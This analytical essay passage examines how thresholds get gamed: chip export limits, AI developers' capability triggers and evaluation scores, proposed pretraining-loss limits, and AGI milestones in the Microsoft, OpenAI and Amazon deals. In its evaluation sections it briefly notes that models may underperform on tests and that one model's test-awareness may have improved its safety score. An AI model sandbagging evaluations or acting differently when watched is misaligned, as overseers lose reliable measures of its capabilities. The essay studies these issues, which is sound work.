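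The January rule sets no threshold for interconnect bandwidth or memory capacity, though exporters must report both. A manufacturer would have difficulty designing a new chip to exploit those gaps, because the rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it appeared. The rule also caps exports of each product to China at half the amount shipped to American customers, measured in total TPP. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero.

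Meeting the thresholds no longer guarantees a sale, because officials can refuse any application, so some of the pressure shifts from chip design to those officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

The latest threshold applies to data centres. Chinese companies can rent restricted chips in other countries without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a new rule as a way to stop them circumventing the controls by doing so. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other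 arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 758 H200s.

A data-centre operator can relabel more easily than a chip designer because it could present one large service as several small ones. To prevent this, the rule counts sites that share work and data together as a single system. Operators may still argue about which sites are linked, and Morrison Foerster advise them to consider whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

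### Circumvention or compliance?

In December 2023, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a threshold so that China could use it for AI, the government would restrict its export the very next day. On this view, the thresholds were only a means of keeping certain abilities out of China, so a chip that preserved those abilities defeated the purpose even if it stayed within the thresholds.

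Nvidia said in 2022 that the A800 met the government's clear test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. It said the RTX 4090D also complied fully with the export rules, and that it had consulted the government extensively while developing the card.

The company has the better legal argument. A published threshold defines what manufacturers may sell, and the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade, so it meant to leave some chips unrestricted. Officials also responded to the A800, the H800 and the H20 by changing the requirements for future sales, which suggests they thought the rule had a gap rather than that the company had broken it.

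Whether the designs were gaming depends on the chip. The A800 and H800 come close to gaming, because they kept all the processing speed of the originals and, in the bureau's judgement, most of their value for training. The H20 is harder to classify. It gave up 85% of the H100's processing performance, so it largely respected a rule about training. But it was at least as good as the H100 at some of the work of running models, so someone who thinks the controls should also limit China's ability to do that work would call it gaming.

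The government's aims have also shifted. In 2023 it restricted chips with a TPP of 2,400, and by 2026 it was willing to consider sales to China of a chip with a TPP of 15,832. Kessler defended the change, saying "export controls should evolve with changes in technology", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

### Why the intent is clear

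Nvidia sold the original chips in other countries, so an investigator can see what it would have offered China without the rule. Tax researchers have to estimate that counterfactual by fitting a curve, but a handful of products is too few for such a bunching estimate. Here, an investigator can measure the response by subtracting the modified chip's link speed from the original's. Customers don't want slower links, so the A800's only advantage over the A100 was that Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. The timing and the company's statements also suggest that Nvidia designed the A800 to fit the export limits.

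Judging the chips only by their distance from a threshold would have been misleading, because the MI325X would have seemed the most likely to be designed around the export limits and the A800 would have seemed unlikely to be.

The changes were also real. Customers received chips with slower links or fewer working processors, and could measure the difference. Relabelling played a small part at most, through the exemption for chips not marketed for data centres. The early rules relied on manufacturers' brochures, but false reporting would still have been difficult because a company that understated a chip's speed to regulators would have had to understate it to buyers too. A limit set only in software would not have kept a chip outside the rules, because the Bureau of Industry and Security covered any chip that was "programmable" to reach the interconnect threshold.

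Under the 2026 rule, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must test a sample before each shipment and confirm the specifications in the licence application. The exporter must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch, which would alert the bureau to an unannounced redesign.

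## Evaluation cutoffs and capability triggers

An AI model's score depends on which questions the testers ask, which tools they give the model and how many attempts they allow, so two teams can honestly get different scores for the same model. Measurements of a chip's speed should not vary in this way. Anyone who wants a model to score above or below a threshold therefore has more freedom to influence the result than a chip designer does, and can do so without changing the model.

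Evaluation cutoffs are scores, whereas capability triggers usually describe a level of ability in words. Developers use scores as evidence of whether a model has reached a trigger, but interpreting those scores takes a good deal of judgement.

### How a score becomes a decision

Developers write most capability triggers themselves. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without further safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies also agreed it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under California's SB 53, each large developer still chooses its own thresholds.

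Three prominent examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic, version of July 2026 | OpenAI, version of April 2025 | Google DeepMind, version of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons trigger | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Meaningful help for novices, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
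| AI research trigger | AI progress doubles, or models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | Equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates |
| Who decides | The company | Senior management, advised by an internal safety group | The company's governance bodies |
| What follows | Existing weapons safeguards continue; for AI research, more security work, logging and alignment testing | Safeguards before release | Safeguards, and a reviewed safety case before general release |

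Few of these triggers contain a number. The clearest is Anthropic's doubling test, which means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, "effective" compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, normally grows ninefold a year, so a doubled rate would be 81-fold (9 × 9). OpenAI has a numerical test at a higher level, which a model reaches if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

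The other numbers are mostly in the tests. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a trigger. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its triggers to get some warning. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro model passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company concluded that the model had not reached the trigger, but that a revised version might do so within months. Passing an alert threshold leads to a closer look, after which the developer's employees decide what the score means.

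How much a developer gains by staying below a trigger depends on what happens above it. In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to put stronger safeguards in place before going further with a model that reached a trigger. Since February 2026 it has separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections at the weapons triggers, whatever its competitors do, and will pursue goals from its published safety roadmap at the research trigger. The policy describes those goals as "not hard commitments". The notch at the research trigger is therefore smaller than it was, and Anthropic has less reason to stay below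 that trigger.

### The Claude Opus 4 trial

In May 2025 Anthropic published an uplift trial result that fell close to a marker it had set in advance. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices attempt a series of steps with and without a model, and researchers compare their success.

According to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4*, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had eight to ten people. The control group could use only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Plans scored 25% on average in the control group and 63% in the Opus 4 group, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. Anthropic reported the ratio of the Opus 4 group's score to the control group's as 2.53,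 compared with 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4 model.

Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the added risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would bring significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was about 10% below 2.8, but the groups were far too small to establish whether the true ratio was above or below that level. If each group had nine people and the margins describe the spread of individual scores, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.8 to 3.6. If the margins are standard errors instead, the interval is much wider. With nine people per group, the ratio would have been 2.8 if one person in the control group had scored 23 points lower.

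Anthropic said that it could no longer rule out the trigger and released Opus 4 with the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although a developer determined to avoid extra safeguards could have cited the 2.53 as a reason not to add them. Anthropic called this a precaution and did not decide whether the model had reached the trigger. Sonnet 4 kept the older protections. Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the biological trigger without definitive evidence that it had.

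Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to show that a model was below the trigger. Under such a rule, a result slightly below a marker is weak evidence unless the test is precise.

### Triggers reworded as models approached them

Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. It reduced the security required once a model reached the ASL-3 capability trigger, but did not change the trigger itself.

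The research trigger changed more. In the March 2025 version, Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so compressing two years of progress into one meant growth of roughly 1,000-fold in a year. The February 2026 version still referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic reworded this because readers had pointed out that it could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. The company said it had always meant the rate of progress.

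That reading is harder to satisfy because researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for chips and experiments. By July the policy no longer mentioned 2018–2024. It compared progress both with the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest rate the company had seen under those conditions over at least three generations of models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to this trigger and to the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. The company said it had revised the weapons trigger in May to "better track the threat model of concern".

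Anthropic had already found its earlier research trigger difficult to apply. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the trigger, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Developers justify releases partly with tests that put an upper limit on a model's risk, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that suitable tests are running out. Once a model gets nearly everything right, its score can no longer show that it lacks an ability.

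By the summer the doubling test was very close. Anthropic said publicly that AI research was accelerating "by less than a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report added that the total plausibly exceeded 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and used one of its indicators to calculate a factor of 1.97, 1.5% below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of 15 July, a week after the latest wording took effect, had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the view that they had not.

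*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's wider study put the acceleration at about 2, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. That interval is too wide for the second decimal place to mean much here. Cotra, who works with METR but had no part in the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

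The choice of baseline can easily decide the answer. Suppose an index of ability rose by 10 points a year until 2024, by 15 in 2025 and by 28 in 2026. The 2026 rate is 2.8 times the older rate but only 1.87 times the 2025 rate. Under Anthropic's definition, the 2025 rate belongs in the baseline only if AI contributed little to it. In August the company was fairly confident that other factors explained the 2025 speedup.

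On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, which the policy allows. The announcement counts against the idea that Anthropic reworded the trigger to stay below it. The timing of the rewording also proves little by itself, because an unclear definition is most likely to attract attention when a model gets close to it. Anthropic may even have had a reason to say it had met the threshold, since investors might welcome news that AI is speeding up its research.

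Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster.

### Choices that change a score but not the model

A developer that wants to avoid a capability trigger would prefer a low score, while one that wants customers would prefer a high one. Several ordinary testing decisions can move the score either way:

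- The people running a test decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation.
- They choose the prompt and the tools, such as a web browser or software that lets the model work in stages.
- They decide how many attempts count. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time.
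- They choose the graders, who may or may not give credit for a plan that is mostly right.
- They choose the test items. A model with 104 correct answers out of 200 scores 52%, but if the testers discard ten questions as faulty and the model had answered all ten correctly, its score drops to 49.5%.
- They choose which version to test. A version trained to refuse dangerous requests may do badly on a weapons test even though it has the relevant knowledge.

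The tools a model uses can affect its evaluation score as much as the choice of model. PostTrainBench measures how well AI agents can train other models. Import AI (2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 34.1 on its own and 44.7 inside Locus, a research system built by Intology. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 41.8 without Locus. Opus 5 could have fallen above or below a hypothetical cutoff of 40, depending on whether it was tested with Locus.

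Weak elicitation can be accidental. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or keeping the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of having seriously underestimated its models to be low. Models themselves may also underperform on tests.

A weak test is closer to relabelling than to false reporting, because the score accurately records how the model performed. The score misleads only when someone presents it as the best the model can do.

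### Choosing among several runs

Developers can also mislead with true scores by running a test several times and reporting the result they prefer. Suppose a trigger is set at 50% on a test of 200 questions. The score has a standard error of about 3.5 points because it depends on which questions happen to be drawn. A model that would get 53.5% of all possible questions right is one standard error above the trigger, and it scores below the trigger in 16% of single runs.

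If the developer runs the test five times with fresh questions and reports only the lowest score, the chance of a result below the cutoff is

1 − (1 − 0.159)^5 ≈ 0.58

or 58%. Averaging the five runs would reduce it to about 1%.

| Number of runs | Lowest score is below the cutoff | Average score is below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 1% |
| 10 | 82% | 0.1% |

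The calculation assumes that the errors in different runs are independent. If every run uses the same 200 questions, the runs share much of their error, and a developer gains less by choosing among them. The developer can restore some of the variation by changing the prompt each time.

Nobody can detect this from one published score, because every run was genuine. The evidence is in the runs the developer did not publish, or in a cluster of scores just on the favoured side of their cutoffs.

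*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documents the same effect in the opposite direction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into chess-style ratings, and developers advertise a high rank.

Singh and colleagues analysed about two million comparisons covering 243 models and found that some companies could test many private variants and publish only the rating they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. Even if 27 variants were equally good, the highest rating would exceed their true level by about two standard errors on average. To see how much luck affected ratings, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. In their simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the expected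 rating by about 100 points.

They also found unequal access to the voting data. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with openly available parameters together received 29.7%. When the researchers trained a model on more of this data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related automated test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena replied that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could take part. It said that a released model's rating is eventually based on new votes, so the effect of early luck fades. It also argued that picking the best variant is not a distortion if that variant really is better, and that the ArenaHard result is weak evidence about human voters because an AI model judges that test.

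New votes are a good answer to the problem of luck, but they don't help if the developer releases a different model from the one it tested. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on LMArena. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy had not matched what it expected from developers, and it changed the policy. Safety tests have no equivalent of new votes, because the public does not keep testing a model's ability to help make weapons.

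### The dispute over limits on pretraining loss

One way to avoid these choices is to measure something simpler than performance on tasks. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training run but before reinforcement learning. In symbols,

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln(p_i)

where n is the number of tokens in a sample of text and p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better prediction means lower loss. Perplexity is e^L, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o is 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the right token. For GPT-6.2 Astra it is 0.761, or about 47%.

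Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the proposal in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Loss would summarise many abilities in a single number, including ones that nobody has thought to test, and developers could measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

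Such a limit could soon matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times faster than before. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. At that pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to using it alone as a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports his figures in detail. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

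| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measured loss on different texts, so only models from the same company can be compared. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss can't measure. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining.

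Kaplan also argued that developers could game a loss limit with almost no downside. They normally make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change how they do this. They could also train for a slightly different objective, or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format. The loss would look worse, but the model could be just as good after reinforcement learning. Customers pay for the finished model and don't care about its pretraining loss. To get a lower capability score, however, a developer would have to sell a worse product or misreport the result, which an auditor would be more likely to catch.

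Kaplan suggested that a developer could also relabel pretraining by moving ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement. The measured loss would be accurate, but the model would not really have finished pretraining.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that loss can be gamed. Their example is a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have infinite loss on any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but might be unsure whether a new training objective or a strange way of dividing text into tokens counted as gaming. They would still welcome a loss limit judged by a reasonable third party, because they expect people to notice the worst abuses and improve the standard.

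Even honest comparisons of loss between companies need an adjustment. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. A passage with a total loss of 90 has a loss per token of 0.90 if it is split into 100 tokens and 0.69 if it is split into 130, although the prediction is equally good. OpenAI staff replied that this was easy to correct. Measuring loss per character would correct it, provided that everyone used the same text.

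Kaplan's most contested argument is that a loss limit could make AI more dangerous by giving developers a reason to apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Mistakes in how developers reward a model during reinforcement learning can teach it bad behaviour. As evidence, he gave misalignment scores (lower is better) for four models that went through similar later training. The scores improved with the size of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

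Four models from one company are weak support for a general rule, and Kaplan called the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested, which could have improved its score. Lower loss also carries a risk, because models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves human overseers less to inspect. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve too.

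The objections about reinforcement learning and gaming are stronger because they depend less on how future models will behave, and self-interest doesn't obviously explain them. Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the index in November and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, so a limit on the index might well constrain Anthropic first. But Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's model in its public one, and it had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model. A capability index would measure capabilities that pretraining loss misses, but developers would again have to agree on how much effort to put into testing a model.

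## Contracts that turn on an AI milestone

A contract milestone usually concerns a single event at one company, and the two parties want different outcomes, whereas a law applies one threshold to many developers, most of whom want to be on the same side of it. For example, if a developer must share revenue with a partner until its AI reaches a specified level, the developer benefits if the milestone is met early and the partner benefits if it is met late. Both parties therefore have a reason to influence the result and to watch each other. They also wrote the definition of the milestone themselves, often in a document that outsiders never see.

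### Borrowers just inside their loan limits

The closest established evidence comes from business loans. Loan agreements often contain covenants, which are promises to keep a financial measure within a limit. For example, a borrower might have to keep its current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term liabilities) at 1.5 or more. If the ratio falls to 1.49, the lender can usually demand repayment, though it often renegotiates on tougher terms. A covenant is therefore a notch. More than a quarter of listed American companies violated at least one financial covenant between 1996 and 2005.

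*Large–Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* (Dichev and Skinner, 2002) used Dealscan, a database of private corporate loans, to measure how close borrowers were to the financial limits in their loan contracts. Fewer loans than expected narrowly broke a limit, and more than expected narrowly met one. Lenders had set the limits tightly, as "trip wires", and many borrowers that broke them were not in financial distress.

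A borrower can often move the ratio without lying. Suppose a company has short-term assets of $148 million and short-term liabilities of $100 million, a ratio of 1.48. If it uses $10 million of cash to pay suppliers early, its assets fall to $138 million and its liabilities to $90 million, so the ratio rises to 1.53. The payment is real and the accounts are accurate, but the lender is hardly any safer. The company could also delay writing down stock it can't sell, or hide a bill. All three would add to the cluster just inside the limit.

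Bordeman and Demerjian (2022), in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?*, repeated the study with different bin widths, another way of calculating the distance to the limit and another statistical test. The result mostly held, but it was sensitive to bin width. They also found the pattern in data from 2000 to 2019, but not for the most common type of financial covenant. Measurement error may be part of the reason. Researchers usually calculate the borrower's ratio from its published accounts, but the lender and borrower can agree on their own definition of debt or earnings. An error of a few per cent would make some borrowers that stayed just within the limit appear to have broken it, which would make the jump at the limit harder to detect.

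Researchers could pool these loans because many contain similar covenants. But most AI milestones appear in only one contract, so a court case is a better guide to how a dispute over a milestone might go.

### A missed milestone in court

When one company buys another, the price sometimes includes an earn-out, an extra payment the buyer owes only if the acquired business later reaches a milestone. The buyer then controls the business and saves money if the business misses the milestone. In 2019 the healthcare company Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash and promised up to $2.35 billion more for later milestones.

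Auris's robots reached none of the milestones. J&J could offer an innocent explanation, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had changed the type of clearance it required for some surgical robots, as Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026) explains. Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of Auris's former shareholders. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), they argued that J&J had not made the commercially reasonable efforts it had promised and had used fraud to get Auris to accept one of the contingent payments.

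The trial judge agreed with the shareholders in 2024 and awarded them more than $1 billion. The judge found that J&J had "almost immediately" broken its promise to prioritise regulatory approval of the main robot, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *J&J's Earnout Appeal Turns on Gaps in $3 Billion Robot Deal* (2025). In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the ruling, including the finding of fraud, according to Potter Anderson's case summary, *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. Two weeks later the trial court entered an agreed final judgment of about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the shareholders' law firm.

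J&J won on one point. The contract tied one milestone to a particular type of FDA clearance, but the FDA then required a different type. The trial judge extended J&J's duties to the new type under the implied covenant of good faith, which lets courts fill gaps the parties did not foresee. The Supreme Court applied the contract as written and reversed $300 million of the award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Plain Language of Merger Agreement* (2026). A contract that names a particular AI benchmark has the same weakness, because testers often revise or abandon benchmarks within a couple of years.

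A similar dispute could easily arise in AI. A company might buy a start-up and agree to pay its former owners more if the start-up's next model reaches a certain score. The buyer could avoid the payment by giving the team too few chips to reach it. The reported score would be accurate because the model would be weaker, so the former owners would need the buyer's records of how it divided chips among its projects to prove their case.

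### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The best-known AI milestone in a contract is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities across most intellectual work. Microsoft, which has invested in OpenAI since 2019, would have lost some of its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI had reached AGI. Until October 2025, only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had been reached, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft therefore depended on OpenAI's judgement, even though OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early.

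A financial test reportedly limited the board's freedom. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under an agreement from the previous year, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. OpenAI was losing money, so this definition favoured Microsoft. But the test depended on a forecast of what the systems could earn, and OpenAI could have met it sooner by assuming higher prices, cheaper chips or more years of profit.

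The companies changed the terms twice. OpenAI (2025) announced an independent panel in October 2025, and OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment in April 2026 that replaced most of the known AGI triggers with dates.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Continue until a panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Run to 2032, including models made after AGI | Run to 2032, but are no longer exclusive |
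| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | End when the panel verifies AGI, or in 2030 if that is sooner | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through programming interfaces | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, apart from US national security customers | On any cloud |

Under the October terms, the panel could verify AGI only after OpenAI declared it. This protected Microsoft against a premature declaration but did not prevent a late one. A delay would have benefited Microsoft, which kept its payments and exclusive rights for as long as OpenAI had not declared AGI. The announcement did not define AGI or specify who would choose the panel, and either the definition or the choice of panelists could have decided the result.

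Microsoft did have one reason to want an earlier declaration. If it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which OpenAI described as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. Microsoft would then have faced the same questions about which operations to count that a developer faces near a legal threshold, but from OpenAI instead of a regulator.

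The payments gave OpenAI a financial reason to have AGI verified sooner. The rate was 20% and stayed the same after April, according to Quartz (2026). If it applied to all of OpenAI's revenue, and that revenue was $50 billion a year, verifying AGI one year earlier would have saved OpenAI about $10 billion. Since April the payments have been "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so OpenAI can no longer end them by declaring AGI.

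Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* reports a $38 billion cap on OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. If the cap covers payments from April 2026 onwards, payments of $10 billion a year would reach it in 3.8 years, before the end of 2030. OpenAI would then have paid the full amount however it defined AGI. The companies removed the AGI test from the payments, with no public sign that a panel had ever applied it.

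### Investments and pay that depend on a milestone

Amazon's investment in OpenAI gave OpenAI another reason to reach a milestone early. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion and committed to buying another $35 billion of shares later. The commitment letter, *Equity Commitment* (2026), required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares if OpenAI prepared to list on a stock exchange or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. The published copy omits the definition of that event.

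*Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* (Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes) reported that the investment could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI. GeekWire took a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a sign that the investment did not depend on AGI: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." The remark doesn't settle the matter, because it is about deals that stop at AGI, and Amazon's payment would have started then.

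OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon then had five business days to buy. Amazon could challenge a doubtful notice in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which tried the Auris case. The letter limited money claims to the unpaid part of the commitment, except in cases of intentional fraud or wilful misconduct. A deliberately false notice could therefore have led to larger money claims than a generous reading of the definition.

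The incentives also depended on the value of OpenAI's shares. The letter fixed the number of shares and the total price, which works out to about $688 each. If the shares were worth less than that, OpenAI would gain by declaring the event early, and Amazon would want to delay. If they were worth more, Amazon would want to buy early, and OpenAI might prefer to sell new shares to someone else at a higher price.

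Amazon could buy whenever it liked. It paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion soon afterwards, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. OpenAI had neither listed its shares nor reached the technical milestone, according to 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI，持股约5%，OpenAI估值8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. An outsider would therefore have been wrong to take the payment as a sign that OpenAI had reached AGI. People familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to pay in full only after the April amendment let OpenAI use other companies' clouds.

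Some milestones leave almost no room for dispute about whether they have been met, but still affect the parties' bargaining power. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI stood to lose up to $10 billion if it did not convert to a for-profit structure by the end of 2025. It needed Microsoft's approval, and Microsoft seems to have used the deadline to win concessions, including the expert panel.

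Tesla's 2025 pay award to its chief executive, Elon Musk, depends on product milestones. The company's 2025 proxy statement divides the award into 12 parts, each of which requires Tesla to meet both a market value target and an operating target. The operating targets include 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, 1 million robots delivered and 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation. Musk gains if Tesla reaches these targets early, but the shares he receives reduce other shareholders' percentage ownership of the company.

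Musk also runs the business that produces the numbers. Tesla could attract subscribers by cutting the price of its driving software without improving it, or build a cheap, simple robot if the definition allowed one. The market value targets, which start at $2 trillion, reduce the incentive to do this because investors would also have to value the company highly. They are only a partial safeguard, since a share price can rise for reasons unrelated to the products.

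### How $20 billion of revenue can appear or disappear

Revenue milestones also depend on definitions, though revenue seems a firmer basis than AGI. In October 2026 OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue for September was about $20 billion below the $70 billion it had indicated earlier, according to *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (The Irish Times, 2026). A source cited in Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* put the new figure at almost $50 billion. The $70 billion figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, according to sources cited in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

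Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a developer's model, and the cloud company keeps $40 and passes on $60. If the developer counts the sale gross, it records $100 of revenue and $40 of costs. If it counts the sale net, it records $60 of revenue and the same profit. Under accounting rules, the choice generally depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it, which can be hard to determine when the developer supplies the model and the cloud company runs it.

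If an investor had promised OpenAI money once its annualised revenue passed $60 billion, the gross figure would have triggered the payment but the net figure would not have, even though customers paid the same amount either way. Choosing the gross figure would be relabelling, though possibly legitimate unless the contract specified the method. The choice between gross and net could also decide whether a smaller developer exceeds California's $500 million revenue threshold.

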